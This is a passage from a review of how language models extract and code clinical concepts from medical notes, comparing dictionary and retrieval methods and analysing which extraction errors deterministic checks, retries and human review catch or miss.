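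The oldest way to avoid nonexistent codes is to use a program that can return only codes from its dictionary. One such program, KIRI, won the contest that Davidson and colleagues describe, which had 553 registered entrants. KIRI builds its dictionary from annotated notes, expands it with outside resources, and searches new notes for the entries. It scored 0.420 on overlap, about level with a pair of fine-tuned BERT models at 0.419 and ahead of fine-tuned generative models at 0.378. After retraining on the relabelled notes, it scored 0.505, more than three times the best score from language models given no training examples, though the lack of examples accounts for some of that gap.

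KIRI's score fell from 0.526 to 0.270 on concepts missing from its training notes. The BERT models and the generative models scored even lower on these concepts, at 0.235 and 0.231.

A dictionary can't determine which real code is correct when the same words fit more than one. Annotators usually coded "stable" as "Patient's condition stable" but 15 times as "Symptom not changed". All three leading systems missed all 20 mentions of "Symptom not changed". The annotators may have been inconsistent, in which case the context would not help in choosing the code.

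### Retrieval followed by selection

Retrieval is meant to let a language model use context when choosing from a fixed list of concepts. For "HTN", a program turns the phrase into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the concepts with the closest embeddings. The model then reads the sentence containing "HTN" and picks one of these concepts.

Most of the improvement over a model working from memory comes from the search. *Large language models as medical code selectors* (Anjos de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 437 phrases in Brazilian Portuguese that people had typed into a search engine for primary care codes. GPT-4o working from memory had an F1 of 0.43. Taking the first search result, with no language model, gave 0.80. The best of 33 models choosing from the search results reached 0.87, and five did no better than the first result.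 Models choosing from the results produced almost no invalid codes.

Having a model choose the code can also cost more than it is worth. In *A framework for structuring Thai medical documents*, Tangchitnob, Ponthongmak and colleagues (2026) linked mentions in 200 Thai test documents to SNOMED CT. Letting GPT-4.1 choose among the candidate concepts, instead of taking the first, raised the overlap score from 34.4% to 37.4% but more than tripled the cost, from 1.9 to 6.3 US cents a document. When the scoring also accepted closely related concepts, using GPT-4.1 lowered F1 slightly, from 53.1% to 52.6%.

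Neither step helps when the right code isn't on the list. That happened for 13% to 16% of the Brazilian phrases, depending on the length of the list. The prompt told the models to leave the answer empty in such cases, but they rarely did, even for an unintelligible phrase. About half of the wrong answers were for phrases whose right code wasn't on the list. Sometimes the terminology itself has no suitable entry. In the Thai notes, for example, the medicinal fungus lingzhi was coded as "Mushroom".

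A model needs an explicit way to decline to assign a code. *UMCR* (2026) gives it one tool for reading a candidate's definition and synonyms, and another for rejecting all the candidates and ending the search. *Synthetic Hospital* leaves that decision to a program. Of 53,746 diagnosis mentions, 7.3% kept a code that the program could not validate and had flagged, and 5.0% got no code. The program's lookup found LOINC codes for only 28.9% of laboratory findings, mostly because the rest were diagnoses such as "anion-gap metabolic acidosis", which LOINC isn't designed to cover.

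Small models can choose among candidate concepts. In *A Hybrid Language Framework for Ontology-Based Clinical Concept Extraction*, Eslami, Dligach and colleagues (2026) used a tagger to find phrases, embeddings to propose candidates, and Llama 3 8B to choose among them. They then looked up the codes in the UMLS, the merged collection of vocabularies that MetaMap also uses. Based on clinicians' ratings, the system had an F1 of 0.77, better than cTAKES, but the evaluation covered only ten discharge summaries.

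*Schema-Grounded LLM Extraction for FHIR Patient Digital Twins* (Brens, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds retrieved codes to the prompt and uses constrained decoding to produce a FHIR record. A validator then sends any errors back to the model for up to three repairs. The paper labels its main results as placeholders, so it does not yet provide evidence of how well the system works. A stricter version could have the schema permit only the retrieved codes.

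The best length for the list of concepts in the prompt depends on the model. Karim and Uzuner (2026), in *MasonNLP at MEDIQA-SYNUR 2026*, extracted nursing observations using a schema of 193 concepts, few enough to fit in one prompt. SNOMED CT has hundreds of thousands of concepts, so it needs some kind of search first. They compared the full list with a shorter one that a program selected for each transcript. For Llama 4 Scout, the shorter list raised F1 from 61.3% to 68.9%. For GPT-5.2, it lowered F1 from 77.3% to 76.1%, because the model found more observations but also added more wrong ones, as if the list were a checklist to fill in. With similar worked examples in the prompt, GPT-5.2 did better with the full list, at 80.3% against 77.4% with the shorter one.

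Code then discarded any identifier outside the 193, but some reference answers had "03" where the system wrote "3", and the scoring treated them as different concepts. This trivial difference in format accounted for 147 of the 485 missed items and 159 of the 608 false positives.

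## Which errors deterministic checks catch and which they miss

Ordinary code can test a record filled in by a language model before the record reaches a database. It can search the note for each extracted phrase, look up each terminology code, compare numbers with plausible limits, and check that the fields agree. If a test fails, the program can discard the entry, rerun the model, or send the entry to a person. Like extraction rules, these checks are repeatable and easy to trace.

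### Five entries from one note

Take another invented note.

> Stents x2. Allergic to PCN. Mother had breast ca. Denies chest pain. Furosemide 40 mg once.

PCN means penicillin, "ca" means cancer, and furosemide removes excess fluid from the body. Suppose a model returns five entries and only the allergy is correct.

| Text | Type | Details | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| coronary stents | device | patient; two | No, the note doesn't say where they are |
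| penicillin | allergy | patient | Yes |
| breast ca | diagnosis | patient; present | No, the mother had it |
| chest pain | symptom | patient; present | No, the patient denies it |
| furosemide | drug | 40 mg; daily | No, it was a single dose |

Exact matching searches the note for the string in the first column, usually ignoring capitalization. It finds "breast ca", "chest pain" and "furosemide", so it accepts those three entries, all of which are wrong. It rejects the other two, including the only correct entry.

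The wrong entries pass the check because their words appear in the note and the mistakes are in details the search doesn't cover. Searching for the details too would catch the incorrect "daily", but it would also reject "twice a day" where the doctor wrote "BID", and it would reject "present" almost everywhere because doctors rarely write that word.

Approximate matching accepts two strings as a match if turning one into the other changes few enough characters relative to the length of the longer string.

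| Model's text | Nearest text in the note | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 80 mg | 40 mg | 80% |
| breast cancer | breast ca | 69% |
| coronary stents | stents | 40% |
| penicillin | PCN | 30% |

No similarity threshold accepts "penicillin" for "PCN" and also rejects "coronary stents", and a doubled dose gets a higher similarity score than a harmless expansion of "ca". A table of abbreviations works better, although "PCN" can also stand for percutaneous nephrostomy, a tube that drains a kidney.

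### Asking for a quotation

A hospital can avoid rejecting "penicillin" when the note says "PCN" by asking the model for both the words copied from the note and the standard term. The program then searches the note only for the copied words. But the model can also return "Stents x2" and "coronary stents", and the quotation passes although the term is still wrong. All five entries would pass this check. Brens and colleagues give the example of a model that infers hypertension from a single raised blood pressure reading, where a quotation of the reading would be genuine.

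The program can check whether the quotation is a listed synonym of the term. "PCN" would pass if the list included it, and "Stents x2" would fail as a synonym for coronary stents. Correct terms would also fail wherever the list had gaps, as the Polish hospital's dictionary did.

An exact search may also miss the quotation because models sometimes correct text instead of copying it. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) gives an example in which the source had "Saint - Gaudens", with spaces around the hyphen, and the model returned "Saint-Gaudens". If a model corrected the misspelling "metoprlol", the search would miss a real drug in the same way. Approximate matching recovers some of these quotations, but Semin and colleagues warn that it may introduce new errors.

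Their alternative, LogitMatch, is a form of constrained decoding. When the model starts a quotation, the software permits only tokens that occur in the source text. After the first token, the model must continue the same passage or close the quotation. With the invented note, it could write "Stents" or "PCN" but not "coronary stents" or "penicillin". The method prevents misquotation, but it didn't always raise accuracy. For Llama 3.3 70B, F1 at finding names in general text was 79.8 with LogitMatch and 81.7 with ordinary quotations. LogitMatch also requires access to the model's token probabilities during generation, so it suits hospitals that run their own models.

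Once the program has a quotation, it can calculate the position itself, using an occurrence number if the phrase repeats. Semin and colleagues tested occurrence numbers on lists of random words in which the same phrase could occur several times and only some occurrences counted. Adding the number raised F1 for Llama 3.3 70B from 48.5 to 86.5. It made no difference for names in ordinary sentences, where repeats are rare.

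Searching a note for an extracted value is less reliable when the value is a short string, which can match by accident. In *Dementia-R1* (2026), a clinician audited a model's extraction of dementia-scale scores from 600 clinical notes and found 11 errors. In three cases, the note named the scale without giving a score, and the model supplied one. A search for an invented score of 24 would succeed if the note said "24 hours". In other cases, the model took a real value from the wrong time, which a search can't detect.

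Some open-source tools automate the search. *Introducing LangExtract* (Goel and Kiraly, 2025) presents a Google library that links each extraction to its character positions and highlights it in the text for a reviewer. According to the library's documentation, extractions that the tool can't find get no position, so a program can filter them out. The documentation also warns that models sometimes copy entries from the examples in the prompt. If a model copied aspirin from an example into the record of a patient whose note never mentions it, the filter would remove it.

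The library can also add details that the model infers from its general knowledge. *Alignment and Spans*, a guide to a third-party version of LangExtract, calls the model's attributes "untrusted" because the tool doesn't link them to the text. In the invented note, those attributes include "daily", "present" and "patient".

### Permitted values and codes

All five entries would pass a check against lists of permitted values, since "daily" and "present" belong on any such list. The check catches misspelled or unknown values, but it can also reject correct ones. A list that lacks "single dose" would reject the correct value for furosemide, just as Shen's list would reject weekly methotrexate.

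Code lookup catches nonexistent codes, and in SNOMED CT the check digit catches most of them even without the code list. Lookup wouldn't catch a confusion between breast cancer (C50.9) and chest pain (R07.4), because both ICD-10 codes exist. In *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery*, GPT-5 produced nonexistent codes and misapplied real ones about equally often, so lookup would have caught only about half of these errors.

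### Plausible ranges in an appendicitis system

*Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (Bateni and Abdolali, 2026) describes ClaMPAPP, a system for children with suspected appendicitis. A language model reads a description of the case and fills in 36 fields. Code checks that age is between 0 and 18 years, temperature between 35 and 42 °C, and the white cell count between 3 and 50 billion per litre. XGBoost, a conventional statistical model built from decision trees, estimates the risk of appendicitis.

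ClaMPAPP treats a value outside its allowed range as missing. Bateni and Abdolali preferred this to moving the value to the nearest limit. If the model drops the decimal point from a temperature of 38.7 °C and returns 387, moving it to the limit would record a life-threatening fever of 42 °C, whereas ClaMPAPP records no temperature. XGBoost can handle the missing value because its trees learn during training which branch to take when a value is absent.

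A temperature extracted as 37.8 instead of 38.7 would pass the range limits, and Bateni and Abdolali acknowledge that their safeguards detect implausible values better than plausible wrong ones. The limits can also delete true values. A child having chemotherapy may well have a white cell count below 3, a result a doctor would particularly want to see.

The study doesn't compare the system with and without the range checks, so their effect is unknown. It does allow a rough estimate of the accuracy lost when the data passes through text. XGBoost was right for 89.5% of patients from Regensburg, Germany, when it used the hospital's original table and for 85.1% when a language model extracted the values from a note.

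Some of that loss arose before extraction, when the synthetic notes were written. A program turned each row of the table into sentences, and Llama 3.1 8B reworded them. An audit of about 620 details found that the rewording had dropped or changed 21. The results from a second hospital don't help explain the loss, because every count for the full system is identical to that of a different classifier using the table, apparently through a copying error.

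### Comparing the details with the sentence

Another group of checks compares the model's details with the sentence they came from. After finding "chest pain" in the invented note, the program can run NegEx on that sentence. NegEx finds "denies" just before the phrase and marks the pain absent. The model recorded it as present, so the program flags the conflict. ConText's list of family words could flag the mother's cancer in the same way. The hospital can also require a separate quotation for furosemide's frequency. If the model copies "once", the program can use a table of synonyms to determine that this doesn't mean "daily".

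Mistakes by NegEx and ConText do less harm when the tools check entries than when they extract them. If NegEx wrongly marks a finding as absent, the check sends a correct entry to a reviewer, who looks at it for a few seconds. In a purely rule-based pipeline, the same mistake would go into the record.

Some consistency checks compare extracted fields with each other and don't need the note. A program can multiply the dose by the frequency and compare the result with a stated daily total, or flag a patient whose record lists both a penicillin allergy and a penicillin prescription. It can't determine which field is wrong, and in the allergy case both may be correct and the patient may be in danger.

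The table below shows which common errors each check catches. "Yes" means the check flags the entry, and "partly" means whether it does depends on the design, such as whether the frequency has its own quotation.

| Entry | Matching to the note | Permitted values | Code lookup | Range | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug the note never mentions | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| "Coronary" added to "stents" | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly |
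| Mother's cancer recorded as the patient's | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Denied pain recorded as present | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Single dose recorded as daily | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
| Nonexistent code | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Real code for the wrong concept | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Temperature of 387 instead of 38.7 | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Temperature of 37.8 instead of 38.7 | Yes, unless 37.8 is also in the note | No | No | No | No |
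| True value from the wrong date | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Entry missing from the record | No | No | No | No | No |
| Correct "penicillin" where the note has "PCN" | Yes, wrongly | No | No | No | No |

### Hallucination and modelling error

*Computable Phenotype for Identifying Undiagnosed Hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome* (Arvan, Feinstein and colleagues, 2026) is a research protocol for finding people with a hereditary disorder of connective tissue. It counts the errors that matching can catch separately from the rest. The researchers will first use rules and medical vocabularies to find candidate mentions in clinical notes. A language model inside the hospital's own network will then confirm or reject them.

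The model must return each mention as a tagged stretch of the original note. A program labels any stretch that doesn't occur there word for word a hallucination and discards it. Constrained decoding limits the model's answers on whether a finding is present, when it occurred and what it relates to. Any mistake that remains is a "modeling error", such as a real phrase with the wrong date. Two clinical experts will review the charts of 300 patients, and the team will trace each wrong prediction to the extraction or to the later statistical model.

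By these definitions, "coronary stents" and "penicillin" are both hallucinations, although one is wrong and the other right, while the patient's breast cancer is a modelling error. A doctor reading the record would probably consider the cancer the worst invention of the five. The distinction is useful to engineers because the two kinds of error need different fixes. But a hallucination count could mislead as a measure of safety, because a pipeline that discards every unmatched phrase will by definition have none left. The protocol appeared in August 2026, and the team expects results in early 2027.

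### What checking added in one measured system

In *VERGE*, Hooman, Nigam and colleagues (2026) used primary care notes from Parkland Health in Dallas to measure the effect of checks. The system decides which of seven findings each note documents: six possible warning signs of bowel cancer, such as rectal bleeding, and a family history of the disease. A clinician had labelled 4,033 note-finding pairs.

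Llama 3.1 8B first gives an answer with supporting text. A program compares that text with the note, using exact search and then looser measures of similarity. The same model checks whether the text supports the finding. For negative answers, the system searches the note for synonyms of the finding. If a check fails, the model receives a list of the problems and reconsiders its answer, for up to five rounds.

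Precision rose from 0.764 to 0.849, while recall stayed about the same (0.705 to 0.702). False positives fell from about 153 to 88, and the system lost about two correct findings.

Text matching probably accounted for a small share of the 367 answers that the checks flagged, though the study doesn't report results for text matching alone. In 222 of those answers, the quoted text didn't support the finding clinically. Quotation problems were much rarer, with 46 weak matches, 13 missing quotations and 8 quotations that had no basis in the note. In one case, the model answered that a patient had abdominal pain and correctly quoted a sentence about rectal bleeding. A language model's judgement caught this error, so a programmer can't read the condition behind it.

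Hooman and colleagues also tried a rule-based system that combined a dictionary with ConText. Its precision was 0.846, almost the same as the full pipeline's, and its recall was 0.613. Such rules might therefore work well as a check on a language model's positive answers, though the study tested them only as a competing system. The labels came from a single clinician, and a larger model would probably have made fewer errors.

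### When the program asks again

The simplest response to a failed check is to ask the model again, but at temperature zero an unchanged prompt will usually produce the same answer. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) recommends adding the faulty reply and a description of the problem to the new prompt. It also recommends limiting the number of attempts, stopping if an answer repeats, and then passing the case to a person or a stronger model. The code in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) follows a similar plan and, like Shen's program, allows at most three retries.

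Retries help only with errors that the check can detect. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) makes this point about computer code and finds that extra attempts are more useful when each one gives the model new information. It recommends that a check report where the failure occurred, the actual result and the expected result.

A retry can also make a record worse. Suppose the program reports that "penicillin" is not in the note. The model may correctly answer "PCN", or it may drop the allergy, and a record without the allergy passes every check. Similarly, if the model correctly records "once" as "single dose" but that is not a permitted frequency, it may change the entry to "daily", which is wrong but passes.

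In the Dallas results, the checks and retries corrected 98 labels and made 35 correct ones wrong. For rectal bleeding, they made 20 corrections and introduced 1 error, but for diarrhoea they made 2 corrections and introduced 7 errors. If the model can't supply a quotation for a corrected positive answer, the system changes the answer to negative. Hooman and colleagues found that the system sometimes rejected a bad quotation and defaulted to "No" without looking for a better one elsewhere in the note.

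Missed findings were harder to repair. The team used the model's token probabilities to select 571 uncertain negative answers, 53 of which were real misses. A further review recovered 5 of the 53 but created 35 new false positives.

### What stricter checks cost

A check that discards entries removes some right ones along with the wrong ones. Suppose a model returns T right entries and W wrong ones, and the check rejects a share a of the wrong entries and a share b of the right ones. Then

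new precision = T(1 − b) / (T(1 − b) + W(1 − a))

new recall = old recall × (1 − b)

Exact matching raises precision when it removes a larger share of the wrong entries than of the right ones, but it lowers recall whenever it removes any right ones. Suppose a set of notes contains 100 true entities, and a model extracts 90 of them correctly and adds 10 wrong ones. If exact matching removes 30% of the wrong entries and 10% of the right ones, it discards three wrong entries and nine right ones, leaving 7 wrong and 81 right. Precision rises from 0.90 to 0.92, but recall falls from 0.90 to 0.81 and F1 from 0.90 to 0.86.

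As models improve, the same check discards more good entries for each bad one. With 99 right entries and 1 wrong one, it discards 33 good entries for every bad one. In the discharge summaries that Schwethelm and colleagues studied, doctors marked 14 of 13,744 items as fabricated. A check that wrongly rejected 1% of the items would discard about 137 good ones to catch at most 14. With an accurate model, flagging a failed entry for review therefore makes more sense than deleting it.

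### Which entries people should review

Human review can catch errors that no rule covers, but only if the entries containing them reach the reviewer. In Dallas, the system sent 61 answers (1.5%) to a person. At the reported precision and recall, it still had about 88 false positives and 209 missed findings. Even if all 61 had been wrong, more than three-quarters of the errors would have gone into the database without review.

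Li, Deslandes and colleagues (2026), in *Who Fails Where?*, propose choosing the extraction method by type of field. Their test involved filling 185 fields from each of 49 ultrasound reports on endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows outside it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, running on a single personal computer, got 86.0% of fields right, and a research assistant working by hand got 98.4%, which is about 26 errors per report for the model and 3 for the assistant.

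The model was right on 97.3% of dates and 92.7% of numbers, but only 80.0% of text fields and 77.3% of fields with a fixed list of categories, where it had to interpret negation or match a doctor's wording to a category. The research assistant's mistakes were mostly in data entry, such as putting a three-dimensional measurement into one field instead of three. Code can catch that kind of mistake, whether a person or a model makes it, but it can miss a wrong category because the value is still on the allowed list.

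Li and colleagues therefore suggest having the model draft the record, using code to flag mechanical errors, and having people review the fields that need interpretation. They didn't test this arrangement. Of the 185 fields, 157 are categories and 19 are text, so reviewing all 176 would mean checking 95% of the record. The hospital would have to choose a much smaller set, such as the fields that affect treatment.

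Selecting whole reports for review may work better. The model's accuracy fell below 65% on a few reports, typically those with unusual formatting or many negated findings. A program could count negation words and missing headings and send the reports with the most of either for full review. Naming the seven most important fields in the prompt raised average accuracy only from 87.0% to 88.8%, a small change compared with the variation between reports.

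If staff have entered the data by hand, a program can compare their values with the model's and send the differences to a reviewer. In the prostate cancer study, Nachbar and colleagues found that the model gave a specific value that differed from the reference in 8.6% of the test cases. Because staff had also made mistakes, a difference doesn't show which value is wrong, and the comparison can't catch an error if staff and the model both made the same one.

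Some teams rely only on people to find fabricated content. *CliniCIRCA* (2026), which builds timelines from the discharge summaries of mental health patients, used language models to help judge other qualities of its output but left unsupported events to human annotators. The annotators had to establish that nothing in the note supported an event, and the team didn't trust a model to recognise subtle, plausible fabrications.

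Links to the source speed up review if they are precise. In *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (2026), a model cited a passage as evidence for its answers about clinical events. About 86% of the cited text fell within the reference evidence, but the average citation covered a third of the note, and a reviewer would have to read all of that to check a single entry.
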